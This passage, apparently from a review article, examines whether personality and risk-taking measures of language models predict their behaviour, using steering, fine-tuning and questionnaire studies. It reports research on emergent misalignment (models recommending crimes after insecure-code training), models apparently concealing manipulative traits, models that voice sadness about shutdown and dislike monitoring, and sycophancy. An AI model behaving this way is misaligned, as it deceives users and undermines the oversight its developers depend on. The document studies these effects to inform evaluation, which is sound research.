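Directions built from task instructions looked most likely to carry a risk-taking trait, because they shifted answers on both kinds of test. But "flip as many cards as possible" also tells the model to produce a large number. To check how much this mattered, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more directions from contrasts that don't involve risk. One contrasts turning many cards with turning few, another contrasts choosing a large number with choosing a small one, and a third contrasts a card-game sentence with a similar sentence about boxes that keeps the same count. Others capture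 the format of a rating scale, or the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with a questionnaire item.

They then subtracted the part of each risk direction that lay along these wording directions. In the three-number example, if the risk direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a wording direction is (0, 0, 1), the overlap is 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 × (0, 0, 1) leaves (0.6, 0, 0). If steering with the remaining direction has the same effect as before, the wording was not responsible for that effect.

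The task instructions kept only 32% of their behavioural effect (95% interval 18% to 47%), or 14% when averaged differently across methods and models. The remaining effect didn't exceed the threshold at any dose. The directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their behavioural effect. On the questionnaires, the three kinds of direction that had changed self-report each kept about 65% of their effect.

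A fair objection to this control is that subtracting "large number" also removes part of the behaviour the instruction was meant to produce, because taking more risk in the card task means naming a larger number. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may be part of the intended policy. Still, the direction from "turn over many cards" moved answers in the card task about one and a half times as far as the instruction to take maximum risks, without using the word "risk". An experimenter who saw only the effect of the risk instruction would have attributed it to risk-taking.

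The questionnaires have a similar weakness. Directions derived from requests for large quantities moved the Big Five score about as far as several of the personality directions did. DOSPERT has no reverse-keyed items, so a general push towards high ratings would raise its score regardless of their content. This could explain some of the large effect of task instructions on DOSPERT, although most of that effect remained after the subtraction.

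The directions that move behaviour and those that move self-report are also nearly at right angles, so adding one hardly changes the position along the other. A behaviour direction kept 92% to 97% of its effect after everything it shares with the self-report directions was removed. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that, in all four models, a researcher with access to the activations can push reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions.

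Erasing the wording directions from the model itself gave a less clear result. When the researchers erased all twelve from the model's activations at every layer, steering no longer changed the questionnaire answers, whereas erasing twelve random directions barely reduced the effect. But erasing the wording directions also changed the unsteered model's answers, so it may have disrupted the model's ability to fill in a rating scale. The result therefore doesn't establish that all the self-report effects depend on wording.

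These results don't rule out a shared direction. The researchers tried five ways of turning a personal description into a direction, but all five assume that the trait is a single direction in the activations, so they would miss a trait with a more complicated form. The models are also small, and each behavioural measure is a single decision, whereas risk in an agent that works for hours accumulates over many steps.

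### Sparse features for the Big Five

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about trait-like directions. They studied one 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using sparse features instead of differences between averages. A sparse feature is supposed to correspond to one fairly specific property, whereas a difference between averages mixes everything that separates two sets of texts.

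For each Big Five trait, a language model wrote 500 pairs of short reactions, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. In one situation, a boss needs a project by the end of the day. A conscientious person organises their tasks to meet the deadline, and an unconscientious person puts the work off. Keeping the situation the same within a pair prevents features from being selected merely because they reflect the topic. A feature became a candidate if it was active in at least 80 more texts on one side of the trait than on the other, and in at least 20% of the texts on one side.

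Many features whose activity differs between the two sides have no effect on the model's answers when a researcher adds them. One was active in 88% of the texts on one side and 10% on the other, yet the steered model gave almost the same bland answer at every strength. So Zhang and colleagues also steered the model with each candidate feature at seven strengths and had it answer six questions about how it would behave. For each question, a judge decided whether the answers were coherent and moved from one pole of the trait to the other.

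The pass rule was lenient, since a candidate had to succeed on only one of six questions. If the judge wrongly accepted a useless feature on 5% of questions, the feature would have a 26% chance of passing. The judge was a language model, and a psychologist reviewed the cases it accepted. In a separate check on 723 candidates, the language model accepted 286 and a panel of three psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common. The panel rejected nearly two thirds of the candidates the language model accepted. Reviewing accepted cases can correct those mistakes, but it can't recover the 35 features that only the panel accepted.

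The later tests are better evidence because the researchers didn't use them to select the features. With one feature per trait, Zhang and colleagues gave the model TRAIT, a benchmark in which a user describes a situation and the model chooses among several pieces of advice. The score is the share of valid answers that pick advice typical of a high level of the trait:

| Trait | Feature subtracted | No steering | Feature added |
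|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

All five traits are in the expected order, although openness hardly moved. At least 94% of the answers stayed valid throughout. This check matters because steering with a difference between averages raised the neuroticism score to 0.93 but left only 14% of the answers usable. In one failure, the model said more than 20 times that it felt stuck. A persona prompt moved extraversion and openness further than the features did, but neuroticism much less.

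Zhang and colleagues then ran the same five features through SocialEval, which scores how well a model handles social scripts that call for skills such as teamwork. Here are some of the scores:

| Feature | Skill | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreeableness | Detail management | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility management | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
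| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Extraversion | Artistic skill | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Neuroticism | Responsibility management | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Openness | Adaptability | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The researchers argue that this mixture of gains and losses matches what psychologists know about people, for example that conscientious people are more responsible. The gains are some evidence for this, since a feature that merely damaged the model would lower every score. But the researchers compared the results with the human literature only after seeing them, and that literature is large enough to explain many patterns. They explain a rise in creative skill under neuroticism by richer associations, and they could probably have explained a fall just as easily.

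Several of the changes also depend on very few questions. The three scores for artistic skill, for example, match 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13. The scores for energy regulation, impulse regulation, conversational skill and persuasive skill are the same to four decimal places under extraversion steering as under neuroticism steering, both when the researchers added the feature and when they subtracted it. Identical scores from two different features would be a strange coincidence and may be a copying error.

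The study does well on one test for a causal trait, since a single change per trait moved choices in situations that weren't used to find the feature. It is weaker on the others. Zhang and colleagues compared their features with a persona prompt and with ordinary steering, but not with randomly chosen sparse features, so we don't know how much an arbitrary feature would shift the same scores. They showed that the features don't depend on particular phrases by checking that they still responded to reworded texts. But they didn't check whether steering works through emotional vocabulary, even though the neuroticism feature responds strongly to words such as "feel" and "overwhelmed".

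Zhang and colleagues added each feature at the highest activity it had reached while the sparse network was being trained. Subtracting a feature can also put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself, because the feature's activity normally stops at zero. The experiment shows that steering this strongly along these directions changes the model's advice. A separate measurement would be needed to tell whether ordinary differences in the features' activity explain why the model gives anxious advice on one occasion and calm advice on another.

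### When the prompt and the steering disagree

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a finer measure than "high" and "low". They had the model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and explain each answer, which gave them a description of each character and a score on every trait. They put the descriptions in the system prompt, asked the model a few general questions, and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they then used linear regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted the characters' scores.

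The directions predicted well, separating adjectives typical of a high level of a trait from adjectives typical of a low level, although the regression had used no adjectives. They were less useful for steering the model. Frising and Balcells gave it ten statements about extraversion, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Steering shifted the choices from one group to the other, but it had limited influence on open-ended answers, and further context in the prompt easily overrode it. Frising and Balcells couldn't steer harder because the output turned into gibberish at strengths above 0.4.

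These directions might predict the scores without producing them, because the character's description was in the context when the researchers recorded the activations. The directions may therefore partly reflect what kind of person the text describes. The forced choice is also a weak test of behaviour, since the model was still describing itself and five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that had supplied the scores.

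The override can be read in two ways. If the trait is a state set up by the context, a new description in the prompt should reset it, and the direction could still represent that state. Frising and Balcells added their vector at the final token of the input, while the description influences the answer through many tokens. If instead the trait belongs to the weights and the direction represents it, steering should still have some effect in most contexts. The irrelevant roles in the risk study are a milder test than a character description, because being a makeup artist doesn't imply much about turning cards. Steering that works only when the prompt doesn't describe a personality can explain little about how a deployed model behaves, since operators usually write long system prompts.

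### Traits that steering can't raise

The largest survey covers 53 traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied persona vectors, directions for character traits that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, to Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They prompted each model to write answers with and without a trait, subtracted the average activations, and added the result at strengths up to 2.5. A language model rated how strongly each new answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits by two numbers:

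- A trait is "natural" if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- It is "steerable" if the unsteered model scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10.
- It is "intractable" if the unsteered model scores below 70 and steering adds little, or if the researchers couldn't obtain a usable direction.

In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and 1 intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable and 29 natural. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or ethical, were natural in both models. Steering most affected traits that the models rarely show unprompted, including exaggeration and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user).

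The labels are useful as descriptions, but the experiment could hardly test a trait labeled "natural". A model that already scores 95 for being ethical has little room to rise, and the same ceiling would hide a real caution trait in a model that adds warnings to everything. Subtracting the direction and checking whether the ethical answers disappear would be more informative. An "intractable" result is also weak evidence that a trait is absent. Zeng and colleagues couldn't get gpt-oss-20b to write "evil" examples, so they couldn't compute a direction from that model, yet a direction from a further-trained copy of it still had an effect.

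Successful steering is weaker evidence than it looks. Changing a model's activations can make it sycophantic, but that doesn't explain why one unaltered model flatters its users more than another. The traits that moved most were also the ones the model ordinarily shows least. The ratings came from gpt-oss-20b, which was judging its own answers for half of the study. Zeng and colleagues compared it with another judge on three traits in a third model and found similar curves, which is reassuring for those traits.

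### What counted as behaviour

Trait directions changed "behaviour" in some of these studies and not in others. The disagreement looks smaller once the outputs are side by side:

| Study | What the model produced | Effect of directions for a trait |
|---|---|---|
| Frising and Balcells | Self-descriptions chosen from a list | Shifted |
| Frising and Balcells | Open-ended answers | Little |
| Zeng and colleagues | Written answers, rated for the trait | Large for many traits, none for others |
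| Zhang and colleagues | Choices among pieces of advice | Shifted, except for openness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers about social scripts | Gains and losses |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | A number of cards or pumps | No more than random directions |

The clearest effects are on outputs made of words that sound like the trait. In one TRAIT item, the anxious advice is to write to someone immediately with an apology, and the calm advice is to give them some space. A direction that makes anxious language more likely would make the anxious option more likely without changing how the model weighs risks or consequences. The number 20 doesn't sound reckless or careful, so the same direction would not change the answers on the card task. This one mechanism would explain both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

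The studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. Zhang and colleagues chose features because they visibly changed the model's answers, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues used whatever directions the subtraction produced. One group looked for the Big Five and the other for risk-taking. Only Kocielnik and colleagues measured their effects against random directions, so some of Zhang and colleagues' smaller shifts might not pass the same threshold. To separate these explanations, a researcher could run both sets of directions on both kinds of test in the same model, along with random directions and random sparse features.

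A model's advice may also differ from its actions, just as someone may tell friends to back up their files and never back up their own. In the caution example, a TRAIT-style item would test whether the model advises a user to check before deleting a folder, and the behavioural test would measure whether the model asks before it deletes the folder itself. A direction that changed only the advice would still matter to people who rely on that advice, but it would be a poor candidate for the cause of both the four caution answers and careful handling of files.

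Card games may also be a poor standard for measuring risk-taking. A large study by Frey and colleagues in 2017 found that people's answers on different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, while behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. People, like language models, therefore show a gap between the risk-taking they report and the risks they take, and psychologists don't usually conclude from it that people have no attitude to risk. In language models, though, the researchers could also change the choices directly. Changing a model's activations along a direction that strongly affected how many cards it turned had almost no effect on how often it pumped a balloon. Neither task alone therefore measures a model's risk-taking in general.

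## Changing the trait by training

Unlike steering or a system prompt, training changes a model's weights and so produces a new respondent, which makes it the closest match to the causal claim about differences between people. A developer can copy model A, fine-tune the copy (train it further on a smaller set of examples), and compare the two, whereas a psychologist can't make a more cautious twin of someone and give both of them the questionnaire.

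Comparing two copies of a model with different fine-tuning is cleaner than comparing models from different companies, because the copies share all their earlier training. Fine-tuning can still be fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than the intended trait. For instance, examples of careful advice may also teach a model to write longer answers, so researchers usually fine-tune a control copy on the same prompts with ordinary replies.

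### Training on one thing and testing another

Suppose a developer fine-tunes model A on conversations in which it asks before deleting files and describes itself as careful. Afterwards it scores higher on the four caution items and also asks more often. A general caution that causes both would explain this, but so would two separate lessons, since the examples contained both. To tell the explanations apart, the developer has to train on only one and test the other:

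| Training examples | If one disposition produces both | If training teaches separate habits |
|---|---|---|
| Only conduct, such as asking before deleting files | Answers to the four items rise, in proportion to their loadings | The answers stay the same |
| Only self-descriptions, such as agreeing with the four items | The model asks before deleting more often | It handles files as before |
| Careful conduct and careless self-descriptions | The two lessons interfere with each other | The model learns both easily |

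A change that carries over does not prove a common cause. People who act carefully often call themselves careful, so a model may have learned from its training text to associate the two. Strengthening one could then strengthen the other directly.

### From conduct to self-description

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues ran the experiment in the first row with risk-taking as the trait. They fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options, for instance a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The training examples never asked the models to describe themselves, but afterwards the models could describe their taste for risk.

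Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B. They asked the fine-tuned model, among other things, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and had it rate its risk-taking from 0 to 100. All of its answers matched the trained behaviour. Either a very small change to a single layer or steering with a single direction was enough to produce this.

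They also fine-tuned copies of another model, one to make risky choices and the other to write insecure code. The directions for the two behaviors were nearly unrelated. Adding the risk direction made the model describe its code as insecure in only about 20% of answers, and adding the code direction made it describe itself as risk-taking in about 10%. If both kinds of training had made the model generally reckless, one direction should have produced both self-descriptions. The models therefore learned to report something narrower than general recklessness.

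The questions about risk were also close to the training examples. Training a model to pick the risky option may make it more likely to answer "risk" when someone asks it to choose between "risk" and "safety". A stronger test would use items that describe risky acts without naming risk.

*ANCHOR* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on 598 replies typical of manipulative, self-centred or callous people, then gave it a questionnaire on these traits that it had not seen in training. Its scores were ordinarily low, but rose by about one point when the prompt said that the test was for internal use and asked for honesty. *ANCHOR* concludes that the model was concealing its traits. The model may instead have taken the new prompt as a request for unflattering answers. In either case, the questionnaire gave different results for the same weights.

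### From self-description to conduct

The best evidence in the opposite direction comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They began with a theory from psychotherapy that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes what people notice, how they explain events and whether they try. They fine-tuned ten open models on about 340 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They made six copies of each model and trained each copy on reactions written from one belief, which was either that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive opposite of one of these.

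The researchers then gave the copies a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, one per belief. They looked at five kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as what the person would do next. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief's reply 31% to 41% of the time. One pattern of change, scaled up or down for each kind of question, predicted the results as well as a separate pattern for each kind. This is roughly what the proportionality test requires of a common cause.

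Behaviour also changed in two predicted ways. Copies trained on the belief that they were incapable chose "I don't know" on factual questions more often than copies trained on the opposite belief, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Without that option, both groups got about the same number of questions right, so a difference in knowledge didn't explain the gap. Copies trained on feeling worthless were less likely to state a need of their own. However, many of the 17 behavioural measures didn't change as the theory predicted. Conformity stayed the same, several measures changed after training on any kind of negative belief, and the belief of being unlovable had no clear effect of its own.

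An incapable speaker would also be likely to say "I don't know", so part of that effect may come from wording. For one model, Wu and colleagues subtracted the model's preference for each reply regardless of the situation. The shift on the questionnaire fell to 6.1 points and was no longer larger for the trained belief than for the others. Much of what that model learned was therefore a general preference for certain statements about itself. This preference could be how a lasting belief appears in a language model, or it could be a habit of speech.

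Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained models directly on questionnaires. They report that training on as few as 36 items about antisocial traits shifted models' responses on behavioural tests, such as moral dilemmas, toward those of antisocial people. These tests were text-based, so a model trained to agree with callous statements could start endorsing callous choices without acting any differently when it uses tools.

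Other self-descriptions have had little practical effect. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), models fine-tuned to claim consciousness also began to express sadness about being shut down and a dislike of monitoring, neither of which the training text mentioned. They stayed cooperative on practical tasks. Training on self-descriptions can change other self-descriptions, but whether it changes conduct seems to depend on the description and the task.

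### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues also discovered emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then recommended crimes and praised dictators in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that slips flaws into a user's code.

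Training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned more broadly, but the effect varies across models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task. This counts against the idea that one malicious character produces both the insecure code and the broader misalignment, because the models learned to write the code first. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment largely because of differences in the length of the replies.

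Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They scored each change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible rate). Control copies with harmless replies changed very little. If a single trait caused all eight kinds, two fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour should have had similar rates of each kind. Among pairs with identical rates on the original eight questions, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what chance would produce.

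Many of these identical rates were probably zero, and eight questions are too few to detect a small change. The profiles also converged when the rates were high. The original rate correlated at 0.84 with the average change across the eight behaviours, so the behaviours have something in common. But the results count against a single trait that accounts for everything, much as the mortality data did for life satisfaction.

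### Looking for the character inside the model

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model along persona vectors, which Zeng and colleagues later used for steering. This shift could account for the model's broad misbehaviour. If the size of the shift tracks how much of the trait the model later shows, a developer could use it as a warning. Even then, the shift might be only a sign of the trait and not its cause.

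Nadaf (2026) intervened on the shift itself in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Qwen2.5-14B processed the same replies twice, once after a system prompt that called the speaker dangerously reckless and once after one that called the speaker careful. Since the replies were identical, the differences in activations came from the description of the speaker. These differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated topics, before any fine-tuning on bad data.

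Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations at every step. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. A candidate for a trait should pass both the removal and addition tests.

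Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples. This would make sense if the bad examples make the model more reckless in general, but it doesn't fit easily with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models learn insecure code first and misbehave later. The two studies used different models, and removing the directions may have blocked more than the character. Nadaf tested only one model, so the conflict is unresolved.

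### Whether self-descriptions keep up

If a new character causes both a model's conduct and its self-description after emergent misalignment, the two should change together. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, and then on correct versions of the same material. Across all 15 models, including the originals, self-rated harmfulness correlated at 0.79 with actual harmfulness.

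Much of this correlation comes from the contrast between untouched and misaligned models. The two measures agreed less after the second round of training. Among the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while actual harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap was largest in the two smaller model sizes. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought these models were nearly repaired.

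Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a clearer split. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each which of two descriptions fitted it, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned one:

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
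|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | Never |
| Bad security advice | 97% | Never |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | Never |

All six copies started from the same weights, so only the training data can explain the difference. The last three did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned on other questions, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 for the original model. The directions in the activations that predicted harmful conduct were nearly at right angles to those that predicted self-rated harm, much as Kocielnik and colleagues found for risk-taking. Conduct and self-description can therefore change together without a single common cause. Testing only the three advice models in the first row would not have shown this.

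### Training a character on purpose

Developers also give their assistants a character deliberately. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a full method for this and applied it to three small models and 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving and malevolent. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model played the character, and they trained the small model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own. Finally, the small model generated conversations with itself and reflections on its character, and they trained it on both.

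Maiya and colleagues distrusted self-reports, so they measured the effect of training by offering a model two traits, telling it to adopt one without naming it, and having another model guess the choice from its reply. They repeated this 25,000 times to rank about 150 traits. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 before training and at 0.87 after all three were trained for the same character. The training evidently gives different models similar preferences, but it included both conduct and self-description, so the results can't show that one produces the other.

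Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, made the test less like the training. They trained four models to take on the character of a moderately risk-averse agent, which would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5. The training used open-ended decisions about subjects such as personal finance and charity. It excluded menus of options with numerical probabilities, which the researchers saved for the test.

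The models became more risk-averse on the menus. When the researchers changed the format again, for instance by hiding the decision inside a larger task, the best of 12 versions of each of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for copies trained directly on menus. Selecting the best versions inflates the 90% and 95% figures, and for the two Gemma models the menu-trained copies did as well or better. Still, a preference that persists through several changes of format is better evidence of a disposition than one that appears only in the trained format.

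However, the training also made all four models prefer smaller rewards now over larger ones later, and it made one of the Gemma models too cautious. A researcher who used this training to show that risk aversion causes some further behaviour would have to rule out impatience as the cause.

### Training models to match their descriptions

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when the trait it declares on a questionnaire matches its behavior in a separate task. If this worked, the questionnaire would become more useful. It might also become valid on the causal theory, because training would have created a causal path from the disposition to the answers. But agreement between answers and behavior would no longer be independent evidence of a trait, since the developer had trained for it.

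A model can also earn the reward by changing its behaviour instead of its answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a related problem. Training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, so the model may learn to describe how it used to act. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported a more encouraging result, that models trained to predict themselves adapted their predictions when researchers changed their behaviour. A developer would have to measure behaviour again after every round of training, on tasks that the training didn't include.

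### Telling a model that it is cautious

Writing "You are cautious" in the system prompt is much easier than training, but it is weaker evidence because it changes the prompt's wording and instructions as well as, perhaps, the model's caution. *The Personality Illusion*, a 2025 study, found that persona prompts reliably changed self-reports but had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour.

Wu and colleagues compared training a belief into a model with describing it in the prompt. Both moved the models' choices towards the belief, but the effect of prompting almost vanished once the researchers controlled for how closely each reply resembled the prompt's wording, while the effect of training remained. Prompts still reproduced the changes in behaviour in 14 of 16 cases, so they can change more than how a model describes itself.

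A model's success with a prompt doesn't show how easily it will acquire the trait through training. In Dhoot and colleagues' study, all four models followed the description of a risk-averse agent about equally well when it was in the prompt. After training, and without the description, the Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions on the standard menus, while the Qwen models improved much less.

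## Predicting behaviour in situations that were not tested

Nobody can test a language model in every situation it will meet, so people mostly want a trait score to predict what the model will do outside the test. Realism about latent variables gives a reason to expect such predictions to work. If caution is a lasting state of a model and produced its answers to Warn, Decline, Unsure and Ask, it should also affect how the model handles a user's bank transfers, which none of the four items mentions. A score that only summarises the four answers gives no reason to expect this.

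The inference also assumes that the state lasts into the new situation and affects behaviour there. For example, a person's height stays the same when they play chess, but it doesn't affect how well they play.

When both assumptions hold, realism implies specific correlations. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the average of the four answers correlates with caution at 0.87. If asking before a transfer has a loading of 0.5, the average should correlate with it at 0.87 × 0.5, or 0.43. Each item should correlate with it in proportion to the item's own loading, so Warn should correlate at 0.40 and Ask at only 0.25, even though Ask is the item about checking with the user. If models have separate habits instead, Ask should be the best predictor of asking before a transfer, and Warn should hardly predict it at all.

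### Predicting from behaviour alone

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people's trait scores are poor guides to what they do in a particular situation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites him for the estimate that correlations between trait scores and such behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20. If behaviour depends so much on the situation, the best way to predict it is to watch what the person does in similar situations.

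Weak correlations with single acts don't rule out a trait, though. In the earlier example, where the trait accounted for 0.30 of the variance in single answers, a model's average over ten contexts correlates at 0.49 with its answer in an eleventh context and at 0.81 with its average over ten more contexts. An operator with thousands of customers may care only about the average, but a user whose files are at risk cares about one decision.

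Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later described stable patterns of behaviour that depend on the situation. For example, a child might reliably be aggressive with other children and docile with adults. A developer could likewise record that a model always asks before deleting documents but never before deleting temporary files. The developer could predict a great deal from that record without a caution score.

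Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests to employers, defines validity without reference to traits. It considers a measure of sales performance valid if it predicts sales performance. It argues that no structures in the brain correspond to the traits psychologists have proposed, so nobody can establish that a test measures one accurately. This argument is weaker for language models, because researchers can search a model's activations for a state that corresponds to a trait and change it. The steering experiments on risk-taking, though, found no direction in the activations that clearly changed both self-reports and behaviour.

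The predictive definition works well when test scores can be compared with observed outcomes. An employer can compare scores with the sales of current staff, but a developer about to let a model run a warehouse for the first time has no earlier outcomes to use. Rare behaviour also takes many samples to detect. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, the developer needs about 30,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

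### Knowing when a correlation will break

Suppose that caution scores correlate at 0.5 with asking before deleting files. Several different arrangements could produce that number, and they fail under different circumstances:

| Why scores and behaviour go together | What would break the link |
|---|---|
| A lasting state of the model affects both | Training that changes how the state affects one of them |
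| The model can still see its questionnaire answers when it acts | Giving the task in a new conversation |
| Developers train for cautious answers and, separately, for careful conduct | A developer who trains for only one of them |

Someone who knows only the correlation can't tell which row applies. Knowing the cause lets a user foresee the failure and suggests which experiment to run first.

Kocielnik and colleagues name the first two rows. In common-cause coupling, a stable state of the model shapes both the self-report and the behaviour. In context priming, the two agree only because the self-report is still in the context when the model acts. An experimenter can easily tell them apart by giving the questionnaire and the task in different conversations.

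### How much a correlation buys

A correlation is easier to judge after translating it into decisions. Suppose a user picks two respondents at random and bets that the one with the higher score will also show more of the behaviour. If scores and behaviour are normally distributed and correlate at r, the bet succeeds with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Another way to use a score is to test 25 models and choose the one that scores highest. The last column gives how far above average that model's behaviour should be, in standard deviations:

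| Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly | Behaviour of the top scorer among 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 53% | 0.18 above average |
| 0.20 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 0.40 | 63% | 0.79 |
| 0.47 | 66% | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 1.57 |

A test with a correlation of 0.20, Mischel's figure for traits in people, is therefore only slightly better than a coin toss for a single comparison. It may still be worth using if it costs almost nothing and the user makes the choice many times, but it is a poor basis for letting one particular model work unsupervised.

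### Broad traits and specific tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then tested their behaviour. The models played the Columbia Card Task, paired names from different social groups with good and bad words, and stated how confident they were in factual answers. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had the models judge moral dilemmas, then gave them the chance to change their answers when a user disagreed.

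About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model, with 82%, was clearly better than chance.

The result is weaker evidence against traits than it looks. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and analysed each language model separately, so a lasting trait couldn't have produced any of the variation in the scores, as in the study by Peereboom and colleagues. The experiment mainly shows that when a model's self-report varies between runs, its behaviour doesn't vary with it. Judging the scores by the pattern expected in humans is also questionable, since a score could reliably predict behaviour in a direction that psychologists wouldn't expect.

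### Asking about the behaviour itself

Many of the same researchers then tried more specific questions, based on the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. The theory holds that what people do depends most directly on their intention to do that particular thing. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. A respondent to a Big Five item might report whether they are a cautious person, whereas a respondent to an item based on Ajzen's theory reports whether they intend to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

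Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two kinds of questionnaire in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Their four tasks were similar to those in the earlier study and covered risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For each task they wrote questions about two opposed policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, and scored how well the model's behaviour matched the policy it had been asked about. In the basic experiment the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation.

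Answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average over the first three tasks. Including implicit bias, where the relation was negative, lowers the average to 0.25. The Big Five did not reliably predict behaviour. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, 3 showed a statistically significant relation, about as many as chance would produce, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Unreliable measurement doesn't explain this, because when the models answered under persona prompts, the average alphas for the Big Five scales were between 0.79 and 0.86, similar to those for people.

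The correlation averaged 0.40 but varied widely between models. Over all four tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these figures compare different runs and policies within one model, so they don't measure how well a user could rank two models.

### Taking the questionnaire out of the conversation

The specific questions look much less useful when the task is in a new conversation. The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour for the main question scale on each task. The last column shows how well each model's behaviour matched between the two settings.

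| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match between the two sets of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

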